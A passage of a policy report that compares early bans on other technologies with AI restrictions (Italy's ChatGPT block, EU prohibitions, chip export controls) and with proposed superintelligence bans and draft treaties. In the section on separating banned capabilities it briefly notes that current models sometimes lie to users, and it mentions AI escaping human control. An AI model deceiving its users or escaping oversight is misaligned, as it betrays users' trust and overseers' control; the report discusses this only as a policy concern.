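Adult businesses also pay more to process payments. Mainstream processors such as Stripe and Square charge about 2.9% of each sale but reject adult businesses, while specialist processors charge them 10.8% to 14.5%. Facebook's owner, Meta, accepts some advertisements for sexual health products but not for products that focus on pleasure. A founder in the sexual wellness business said investors asked how her company could grow if it couldn't advertise on most of the main platforms.

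Payment firms restrict adult businesses partly out of moral disapproval, but also because adult websites have high rates of fraud and disputed charges, and because the firms worry about legal liability. They tend to apply the same rules to the whole sector. One founder had almost no disputed payments and still could not get an ordinary account.

Similarly, the federal Small Business Administration won't back loans to a business that earns more than a trivial amount from products "of a prurient sexual nature". Gilden and Rajec note that this excluded sellers of sexual devices from the government's $659 billion loan programme during the 2020 pandemic. The rule applies in every state, including those where selling the devices has always been legal.

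Investment statistics add little. Of 236,012 American start-ups founded between 2014 and 2023, 12.3% raised a seed round, usually the first substantial investment, and 5.4% raised a Series A, the larger round that follows. In stigmatised industries as a group, 9.6% raised a seed round and 4.2% a Series A, with no adjustment for how well the companies were doing. Only 20 of the start-ups were adult businesses, of which three raised a seed round and none raised a Series A. Even if adult businesses were as likely to raise a Series A as other start-ups, there would be about a one in three chance that none of the 20 did.

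The small number of adult start-ups may be more revealing, since the same database had 4,229 alcohol start-ups. Founders may expect rejection and not try, or many companies that make sexual products may call themselves health companies, as shops in Texas once called their stock educational.

No study seems to have measured how the state bans affected investment. The private refusals probably mattered more, at least in recent years, because they apply nationwide, restrict capital directly, and continued after a court struck down the Texas ban in 2008. The evidence for earlier decades is much weaker, because Jennings and Krawiec began their interviews only in 2022. The bans may also have encouraged the refusals, since banks and card companies are wary of anything that might be illegal somewhere. A direct test could compare how many shops and start-ups opened in Texas before and after the ruling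 with how many opened in similar states that never had a ban. If private refusals were the main obstacle, the ruling should have produced many more shops in Texas but few new companies that depend on venture capital.

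## Observed responses to restrictions on AI

Most restrictions on AI are less than four years old, and governments adopted them after the industry had formed. The evidence mostly covers the first weeks or months after people lost access to an existing product or component. Much more of it concerns users and companies than investors and researchers.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ruled against ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI had released four months earlier. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting large amounts of personal data to train it. OpenAI cut off Italian users and restored access four weeks later, after responding to the authority's concerns. The sudden block let researchers compare Italian programmers with programmers in nearby countries.

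Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied about 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance that a user in Italy released a piece of software on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy's ChatGPT ban, compared with similar users in Austria and France, and then recovered. But only about 2.4% of these users released anything on an average day, and broader measures of their activity didn't change significantly.

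A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced this result with one from more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the four working days from 27 March with the four from 3 April, stopping before the Easter weekend. The block had no significant effect on whether a programmer produced anything on a given day, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 4%. However, Italian users became about a third less likely to close an issue, which usually means fixing a reported bug or dealing with a request.

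Less experienced programmers produced slightly more without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners may lose time to code they can't tell is faulty. The evidence is stronger for the improvement in quality than for the increase in quantity, most of which loses statistical significance after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. They judged experience by the age of a programmer's GitHub account, which is a rough measure.

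Over a longer period, Italy's block on ChatGPT seems to have done more damage. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced Italian programmers' output by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, they reviewed and discussed each other's code 9.6% more. Beginners' output depended most on ChatGPT, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

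The longer period may explain part of the disagreement, since a programmer can finish work already under way before missing the tool, but it doesn't as easily explain why beginners gained in one study and lost in the other. The 6.4% average also includes people who had never used ChatGPT. If a third of the programmers had been using it, those users would have lost about 19% of their output on average. That seems high, since they could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology.

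Some Italians looked for a way around the block, such as a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with other EU countries and estimated that Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point index of search interest on the first working day of the block. The average rise over the week was 21 points. Use of the hardest-to-detect entry points to Tor, a network that hides where its users are, rose by about 10%, although ordinary use of Tor hardly changed. These figures don't show how many people got back into ChatGPT, because people who searched for a VPN may not have used one, and many employers forbid such tools on work computers.

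The only evidence on investors concerns companies that used AI. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian companies more exposed to the technology did about 9% worse during the block than less exposed ones. That is a large gap for the temporary loss of one chatbot, so investors may have feared wider restrictions, or something else may have affected the same companies. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by the same team, found that Italian financial analysts used less AI during the block and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. Nobody seems to have studied investment in Italian companies that develop AI, and a four-week interruption would be a poor test of how a ban affects it.

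### The European Union's prohibited practices

The EU's AI Act has prohibited some uses of AI since 2 February 2025. According to the European Commission, these include social scoring, building databases of faces by scraping images indiscriminately, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Emotion-recognition software is designed to infer how people feel from their faces, voices or other physical signs. Employers may still use it for medical or safety reasons, such as checking whether a pilot is tired.

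Emotion recognition should be the best place to look for effects on business, because companies were already selling it to employers. But there seems to be no study of their funding after the ban, and the evidence on sales is anecdotal. About a year after the ban, UC Today's *EU AI Act Shock*, an opinion article in the trade press, complained that vendors had neither recalled products nor warned their customers. Vendors could have switched the feature off without announcing it, so this doesn't prove that sales continued.

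Companies had little guidance at first on the EU AI Act's prohibitions and little reason to expect punishment. The European Commission approved its draft guidelines two days after the prohibitions took effect, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* listed no formal enforcement action by mid-2026, though it could easily have missed one.

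Because the ban covers only two settings, a vendor could also sell the same software for use on shoppers, or call it a safety tool, much as Texas shops relabelled sexual devices. Nobody has documented how often this happened. Researchers could test for a wider effect by comparing funding for European and American emotion-recognition companies, starting before the ban looked likely.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act, loosening some parts and tightening another. According to Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), key duties for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and credit scoring will now begin in December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in products such as medical devices and toys, they will begin in August 2028, a year late. The delays apply to systems that are legal but regulated, and do not change the prohibitions.

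Legislators also prohibited AI systems from producing child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The rule took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is much higher than the maximum under most laws in this field, but the ban is too recent for anyone to have measured a response.

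### City bans on police facial recognition

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first US city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition (Mehrotra, 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*). Other cities followed. These laws restrict one kind of customer, so private businesses and police forces in neighbouring towns can still use the same software.

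Some police departments subject to local bans soon decided they could still use facial recognition searches run by others. For *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition Despite Bans* (2021), The Markup asked departments how they interpreted their bans. Police in Madison, Wisconsin, said they could use facial recognition provided by a business. Police in Easthampton, Massachusetts, said they could accept results from another police force but not from a business. The police chief in nearby Northampton thought both were allowed, but Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union said the city's law had no exceptions.

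The Washington Post later reviewed police documents and found that officers in San Francisco and Austin had repeatedly asked neighbouring forces to run suspects' photographs through facial recognition. San Francisco's police had made at least five such requests since 2019, none of which produced a match. Austin's had made 13, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. A regional intelligence centre ran some of the San Francisco searches, and the police in Daly City ran others.

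This is displacement, since the same kind of search took place outside the city's control, but the known amount is tiny. If the records are complete, five requests in about five years would mean that the ban ended nearly all official use in San Francisco. But some requests may be missing. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, told the *Post* that "police are using it but not saying they are using it". An informal request to a friend in another department would leave no record.

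The documents also do not show how often these forces would have used facial recognition without a ban. A better study would count searches before and after the bans, both in the cities that adopted them and in neighbouring forces that might have taken on the work. The effect on the companies that make the software is unknown but probably small, because they could still sell to most of the country's police forces and to businesses.

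### State limits on AI therapy

Nevada restricted the use of AI in mental health treatment in June 2025, and Illinois followed in August. The Illinois legislature passed its law almost unanimously, after news reports that therapy chatbots had given people inaccurate and sometimes harmful advice. Under the law, AI may not provide professional therapy or make therapeutic decisions in the state (Silverboard and Santana, 2025, *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy*). The law took effect immediately on enactment and carries penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

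At least one company withdrew from Illinois within days. Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) reported that Ash, an app advertised by its makers as "the first AI designed for therapy", had stopped letting people in the state set up a profile. The company told users in the app that the state was still working out its policy and that "in the meantime, we've decided not to operate in Illinois" (quoted in AEI's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy*). It seems to have been waiting for clearer rules and gave no sign of abandoning the product. Illinois has a little under 4% of the US population, so the company probably lost little business by waiting.

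The law still allowed similar products, including wellness apps such as Calm, which offers guided meditation. A company might therefore drop the word "therapy" from its advertising and keep offering the same product, but relabelling is riskier here than it was for the Texas shops. Baker Donelson's *Illinois Passes Extensive Law Regulating AI in Behavioral Health* warns that advertising "24/7 emotional support" to people in Illinois may also count as offering AI therapy.

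Users had an obvious substitute in general-purpose chatbots. Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* argued that people would keep asking them for help, partly because human therapists are in short supply. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have counted how many Ash users switched. If many did, the law may have moved them to something less suitable. *Illinois Follows Nevada, Prohibiting Certain Uses of Chatbots* describes an April 2025 study in which many general-purpose chatbots responded badly to simulated mental health problems, though this doesn't show that Ash would have done better.

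The governor said the law would protect the jobs of human therapists as well as patients. The ban therefore had supporters with a financial interest in it, which makes the state less likely to repeal it soon. Therapists had more to lose than the new industry, whose lobbying is what economists who study early bans usually worry about.

New York and California also have laws on companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner. These laws require warnings and safety measures but do not ban the product, so they are weaker evidence about bans.

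### Controls on AI chips

Companies have been looking for ways around chip controls for longer than around any other AI restriction. In October 2022 the US began requiring licences to send the most advanced AI chips to China. Like the encryption controls of the 1990s, the chip controls limit foreign customers and leave Americans free to use the product. They restrict something that AI developers need, but do not forbid anyone to develop AI.

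A Chinese company could have avoided the first controls by sending chips to a subsidiary abroad. In November 2023 the US therefore extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. The government confirmed in May 2026 that the extended requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

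Chinese companies could still rent American chips by using them over the internet from data centres in Malaysia, which could buy them. The New York Times reported that one operator ran Nvidia chips in the Malaysian state of Johor for Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Chinese laboratories could keep their staff at home and move only the computing abroad, like the embryo-editing companies that considered going abroad only for the pregnancy.

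A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives its purpose as preventing companies from using data centres in other countries to get around the existing controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main terms:

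- Anyone who supplies advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of computing power. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
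- Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they may lose access to future exports.
- Exporters also need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, has a total processing performance of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Companies train leading models on many thousands of these chips. A Chinese laboratory could still rent enough chips for small experiments without a licence, but far too few to train a new flagship model. The exception would be if it could spread the training across data centres that the government did not regard as linked.

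Data centres in Asia responded immediately by seeking American customers to replace Chinese ones. The rental price of a B300, one of Nvidia's newer chips, fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in November, according to The Business Times. A loss of Chinese demand would explain a drop of this size, but rental prices also move for other reasons, and nobody has compared these prices with those of chips that Chinese companies never used. If the data centres do find new customers, the buildings and chips will stay in Malaysia, but the Chinese laboratories will lose access to them.

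### Delays and substitutes in China

The most specific evidence that Chinese laboratories are slowing down comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Business Times. Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely. Another developer, Z.AI, missed the planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model. One of them thought the new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

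Moonshot's figure is a conditional forecast, and American encryption companies also forecast heavy losses that never clearly appeared. A Chinese company has an incentive to exaggerate the harm if it wants its government's help, or to play it down if it wants to reassure investors.

The new rule also can't be the original reason for Z.AI's delay. The same person partly blamed American companies, which had become better at preventing distillation, where a developer trains its own model on the answers of a more capable one. This costs much less than training a model from scratch. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences around the same time as the US government tightened the chip rules. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors. He attributes this to the chip controls,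 the crackdown on distillation and the immaturity of Chinese chips, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the chip controls.

For several years before that, Chinese developers built competitive models at much lower cost than American ones despite the controls. Better design helped, as did distillation, which partly substituted for computing power. In late November Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and said it performed as well as models with two to three trillion. This looks like induced innovation, but Z.AI might have found the same design without the controls, because computing is expensive and developers in every country want to use less of it.

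Chips made in China are the more obvious substitute. China's national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (roughly $47 billion) in 2024. The first two rounds came before the 2022 controls, so China was already trying to replace foreign chips. The second round was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second. This faster growth is consistent with the controls having encouraged investment, but three rounds are too few to establish a trend. The 2019 round may also partly be a response to American policy, because the US had restricted sales to Huawei, a large Chinese technology company, a few months earlier.

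The controls have also been too erratic to give Chinese investors a clear signal. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the system. In January 2026 a rule in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, set conditions for licensed sales to China, including a cap on shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the number sold for use in the United States. Ten months later the government tightened controls by restricting data centres abroad. A Chinese developer that expects to buy American chips again has less reason to spend years adapting its software to Chinese ones.

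The controls probably slowed Chinese laboratories somewhat and reinforced an existing effort to replace American chips. The size of each effect is unknown because no one can observe what would have happened in China without the controls. Demand for AI chips was also growing so fast after ChatGPT appeared that Chinese chip companies would have attracted more money anyway.

### How the responses compare

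| Restriction | Main responses on record | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| Italian block on ChatGPT | OpenAI withdrew; some users sought ways around the block | The four-week block and four weeks after it |
| EU ban on workplace emotion recognition | No documented withdrawals | February 2025 to mid-2026 |
| City bans on police facial recognition | Officers asked other forces to run searches | 2019 to 2024 |
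| Illinois limits on AI therapy | Ash stopped accepting new users | First weeks |
| AI chip controls | Renting abroad, distillation, Chinese chips | 2022 to 2026, but only weeks under the newest rule |

Companies withdrew quickly when they were easy for regulators to identify and had little to lose by leaving. Italy and Illinois were small parts of a larger market, and neither OpenAI nor Ash had to stop developing its product, so their withdrawals are weak evidence of deterrence. The EU is a far bigger market, and its ban is the only one with no documented withdrawals, but lax enforcement could explain that as well as market size could.

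Evasion by users was the fastest response because it was the easiest. An Italian could install a VPN in minutes, and the order applied to OpenAI, so users risked nothing by getting around it. Police officers also needed only a telephone or an email account to evade restrictions. Displacement in the chip trade took more planning because somebody had to build a data centre, but it was worth far more to the companies involved.

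The speed of substitution depends on whether a substitute already exists. Programmers in Italy could use GitHub Copilot on the first day, but Chinese chip makers were still trying to catch up after four years. A study that ends after a few weeks will therefore detect evasion and withdrawal but miss most of the investment in new substitutes. It can also get the direction of an effect wrong, as the conflicting results for Italian beginners suggest. The delays that Chinese laboratories expect in 2027 are a first guess made within days of a new rule, before anyone knew how many licences the US would grant or how the laboratories would respond.

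## What the precedents imply for proposed bans on AI capabilities

Most restrictions on AI now in force cover one product, one setting or one component. Some legislators and researchers want to forbid all AI systems above a certain level of ability, whoever builds them. Others want to forbid particular uses, or a capability that hardly anyone is trying to sell. Past bans are a better guide to some of these proposals than to others.

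### The proposals

The broadest proposals concern general capability, meaning one system's ability to do many kinds of intellectual work. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until the public strongly supported the work and scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. About 68,000 people had signed by late 2025, according to *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), an article on superintelligence and the law.

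The statement is one sentence long and contains no plan for enforcement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, offer one. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its main terms are:

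- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, except in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Nobody may do research that would make general AI models more capable. Narrow systems, such as self-driving cars, stay legal.

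Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place, and companies would then need a charter from the department. The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support a similar bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

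The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican in the US House, would regulate the speed of AI progress instead. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The sponsors have not emphasised these powers. Their November announcement of the outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), covered safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency powers but did not mention limits on the growth of capabilities.

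Bans on narrow uses do not restrict the underlying technology. The EU has just banned AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and legislators elsewhere could copy the ban. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish such images but did not outlaw the tools. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill from October 2025, would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors.

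The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed banning a capability that has almost no industry around it. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create conscious machines or knowingly risks doing so. He feared that such machines could suffer and that people could copy them in enormous numbers.

### The argument from precedent

Set out in full, the argument that past bans support an AI ban has five premises:

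1. Early bans kept investment in the banned technologies low.
2. They did so because investors had little money at stake.
3. Governments could still ban advanced AI at a similarly early stage.
4. They could separate the banned capability from the work they want to allow.
5. Few countries would host the work that a ban pushed out.

The history of cloning and embryo editing offers little support for a proposal that fails on timing, separation or hosts, though there may be other good reasons to adopt it.

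Few people invested in cloning humans or editing babies, but the technology worked so poorly that most investors would probably have stayed away even without a ban. Advocates of bans have a stronger example in embryonic stem cells, where the methods worked but countries with stricter rules did much less research. This is the best evidence that restrictions hold a field back, although it concerns scientific papers and countries that chose their own rules.

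In the case of embryos, unreliable tools helped deter investment and research. Customers already pay for general-purpose AI models, so a ban on AI capabilities would have to rely mostly on the law itself for deterrence.

The 1998 bills against human cloning are a counterexample to the claim that bans lasted because little money was at stake. The medical organisations and biotechnology companies that opposed the bills were defending treatments that they only hoped to develop. The biotechnology industry gave up reproductive cloning without a fight because it expected to earn nothing from it. This suggests that resistance to a ban depends on how much people expect to gain from what it forbids, whether or not they have already invested in it. If so, a ban on general AI would be hard to sustain even if companies had spent very little so far, because people expect enormous gains from it.

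### Whether a ban would still be early

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Annual figures are easier to interpret. Fortune reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion in combined capital spending for 2026, and Tom's Hardware put their 2025 spending at about $410 billion. In November, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever.

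The four technology companies plan to spend almost 25,000 times as much in one year as Preventive has raised to work on edited embryos (about $30 million).

The most common objection to the comparison with cloning is that well-funded companies are already trying to build general AI, while no such company ever tried to clone a person. The rewards also differ, because a cloning clinic would have to repeat a risky procedure for every customer, while a company that has trained one model can sell access to copies of it worldwide.

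Supporters of a ban can reply that superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so a ban on it would be early even though the AI industry is large. Much of the money pays for data centres that run existing models for customers, a use that Scher and colleagues would still allow. If their owners had to stop training larger models, they could use the same chips to run current ones, much as data centre owners in Malaysia looked for American customers when they lost Chinese ones. A ban would therefore strand much less than $3 trillion.

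The remaining sum would still be very large. If only 1% of planned 2026 spending went to work that a ban would forbid, that would be $7.4 billion, or about 250 times what Preventive has raised. Companies also built many of these data centres because they expected better models to bring in more customers. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets. So the industry that would build superintelligence is already well established, even though the product itself may be at an early stage.

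Large investments don't guarantee that the whole industry would fight a ban. Cappelletti reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have also asked for more government oversight, which President Trump has resisted. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as being "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, and says Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause on similar terms.

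Executives' promises to stop when everybody else stops are weak evidence of how companies would react to a law in one country, because the promises require nothing of them until then. They are better evidence of how companies would react to an international agreement, because companies that had asked for one would find it awkward to oppose it.

A ban with a long lead time might also briefly speed up the work it was meant to slow. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. A company that expects a limit on the growth of capabilities has a reason to train its most capable model before the limit applies. Would-be cloners couldn't rush in this way because they had no working method.

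### Separating the banned capability from permitted work

Embryo editing has a natural boundary, because a clinic either starts a pregnancy or does not. AI development has no boundary as clear, and people who want to ban superintelligence disagree about whether to define it by what a system can do or by what goes into building it.

Sanders and Casar define the banned systems mainly by outcome. Their definition covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching human performance is a much lower threshold than surpassing it, which is the threshold news reports have tended to describe. A prosecutor could argue that the leading models already meet the lower one.

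The bill also targets "precursor characteristics." According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify the system's own functions. Scher and colleagues note that current models sometimes lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs from AI, but a strict reading of "deceive" could cover models that doctors and scientists use now.

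Like Canada's cloning law, an outcome-based definition has the advantage of covering techniques that nobody has invented yet. But developers can't tell in advance whether they will break a ban that uses one. Scher and colleagues write that the field has no reliable way to predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities. A company could train a model in good faith and discover afterwards that it had committed a crime. Cautious companies would stop well short of the line, while reckless ones would dispute any test that showed they had crossed it.

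Limits on computing power avoid this problem, because a developer can calculate the size of a training run beforehand. An H100 chip can perform very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and half of that is a reasonable average in practice. A group with 16 of them, the most that the draft treaty would allow outside monitored facilities, would need the following times:

| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
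|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations | Draft treaty requires approval above this | About two weeks |
| 10²⁴ operations | Draft treaty forbids anything larger | About four years |
| 10²⁵ operations | Sanders and Casar's pause starts here | About 40 years |

These limits weaken as software improves, though they look hard to evade. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year, which would bring it to 1/81 after four years. Sixteen chips would then take about six months to train a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁵ operations today. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed to about a seventh on its own.

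Scher and colleagues would ban some AI research as well as large training runs, though they call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They hope the restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI but concede that they might have to be fairly broad within it. Article I of their proposed treaty (2025) would forbid activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, because nobody knows how much further progress would produce it.

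A ban that has to cover so much of the field does not separate the dangerous capability from permitted work very well. Legal embryo research also makes the banned use easier, but a clinic still has to take the last step, which the law can forbid on its own. In AI, by contrast, a better training method can go straight into the next general model. Supporters can fairly answer that the exemption for narrow systems would protect many of the most valuable uses, including much of medicine. How much it would protect depends on whether narrow systems can keep improving without general research, which nobody has had to test.

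Bans on narrow uses face an easier version of this problem. A website that advertises itself as a tool for undressing people in photographs is easy to identify, but people can sometimes make the same pictures with a general image generator. Legislators have to decide whether to punish only companies that offer the service or also those that fail to prevent people from using their image generators this way.

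### Where the work could go

More than 100 countries never banned human cloning, and no cloning industry formed in any of them. Developing superintelligence would require only one country with enough chips, electricity and skilled people, and the two leading candidates are the countries that any ban would most need to include.

Neither the United States nor China seems likely to stop first. Roll Call reports that Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before a developer in a third country reached the same point. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose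 a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would order the new department to seek such an agreement, but the pause would take effect without one.

The six-month estimate could be too low, because Chinese developers rely partly on distilling American models and would have nothing newer to copy if American progress stopped. It could be too high if American researchers went abroad. Few stem cell scientists emigrated, but a criminal ban would leave AI researchers no lawful way to continue at home. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to this research. If there were 10,000 and one in ten moved to another country, that country would gain 1,000 specialists, enough to staff a leading laboratory.

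Controlling chips is the best answer to the fear that a ban would move AI development elsewhere. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, whereas many fertility clinics can perform mitochondrial replacement, and any competent programmer in the 1990s could write an encryption program. Scher and colleagues would deny chips and chip-making machines to countries outside the agreement. They also want intelligence agencies and police to look for existing chips, since owners might not report them all. They argue that the longer governments wait, the more chips there will be to find.

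Existing controls show that this approach can be effective but can also be evaded. Chinese laboratories expect to slow down if they lose access to American chips abroad. But Hashim and colleagues report that in December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over the alleged diversion of chips to China through Megaspeed. *From Slaves to Synths* warns more generally that a prohibition may drive development "underground or offshore".

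A restriction on data centres would be easier to escape than one on chips. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), another Sanders bill, would stop new data centre construction until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. Companies already use data centres in many countries, so much of the construction could move abroad while the researchers stayed in the United States, unless the final law also restricted chip exports.

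Supporters of these proposals also differ in how much displacement they could tolerate. Scher and colleagues write that the creation of superintelligence anywhere "cannot be allowed to happen even once". By that standard, the restrictions on embryo editing failed in 2018, although they may have prevented many other attempts. Someone who only wants time to improve safety research could find even a six-month delay useful. The precedents suggest that a delay is more likely to succeed than a permanent and universal ban.

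### A more hopeful reading of the past

Matthijs Maas's argument that people underrate restraint applies to superintelligence. Observers in 2050 might find it obvious that nobody would have built it, just as it's easy now to say that nobody really wanted human clones. The treaty's full text cites the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for stopping a dangerous technology in time. But armies had plenty of substitutes for those weapons, so they gave up relatively little. A government that gave up superintelligence while believing its rivals might build it would be taking a much larger risk.

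Scientists' disapproval may be more encouraging, since it discouraged human cloning even in countries with no law against it. If most of the people able to build superintelligence disapproved of it too, there would be less need for a law. The endorsements from AI company employees suggest that some already do, and Hashim and colleagues mention a poll in which voters wanted the next president to support a slowdown. But cloning shocked people before anyone had tried it, while many people use AI every day and like it. A taboo seems more likely to form around systems that have visibly escaped human control than around the next, slightly better model.

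The history of CFCs may be a better precedent for general AI than any early ban. Governments agreed to restrict CFCs in the Montreal Protocol almost 60 years after businesses began using them, so a late restriction can still work. The protocol also limited trade with countries that didn't join, much as the draft AI treaty would deny chips to countries that refused to join. It began with a gradual cut, and the growth limits in the SAFE AI Act would also be less abrupt than a ban. But manufacturers could replace CFCs with chemicals that did the same job, and some manufacturers profited from the change, while current models and narrow systems could do only part of what people hope to get from superintelligence.

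### How the proposals compare

The ratings below are rough judgements. "Willing hosts" means places that have the necessary resources and would probably let the work continue.

| | General capability | Sexual deepfake tools | AI companions for minors | Systems built to be conscious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital at stake | Very high | Low | Moderate; adults remain customers | Very low |
| Mobility of people and computing power | Moderate: skilled people can move, but large training runs need thousands of chips | Very high: small models run on home computers | High: companies can serve users from abroad | High for people; computing needs unknown |
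| Ease of detection | Moderate for large training runs, poor for research | Good for public services, poor for private use | Good for well-known apps | Very poor: no agreed test |
| Demand | Very high | Persistent | High | Low |
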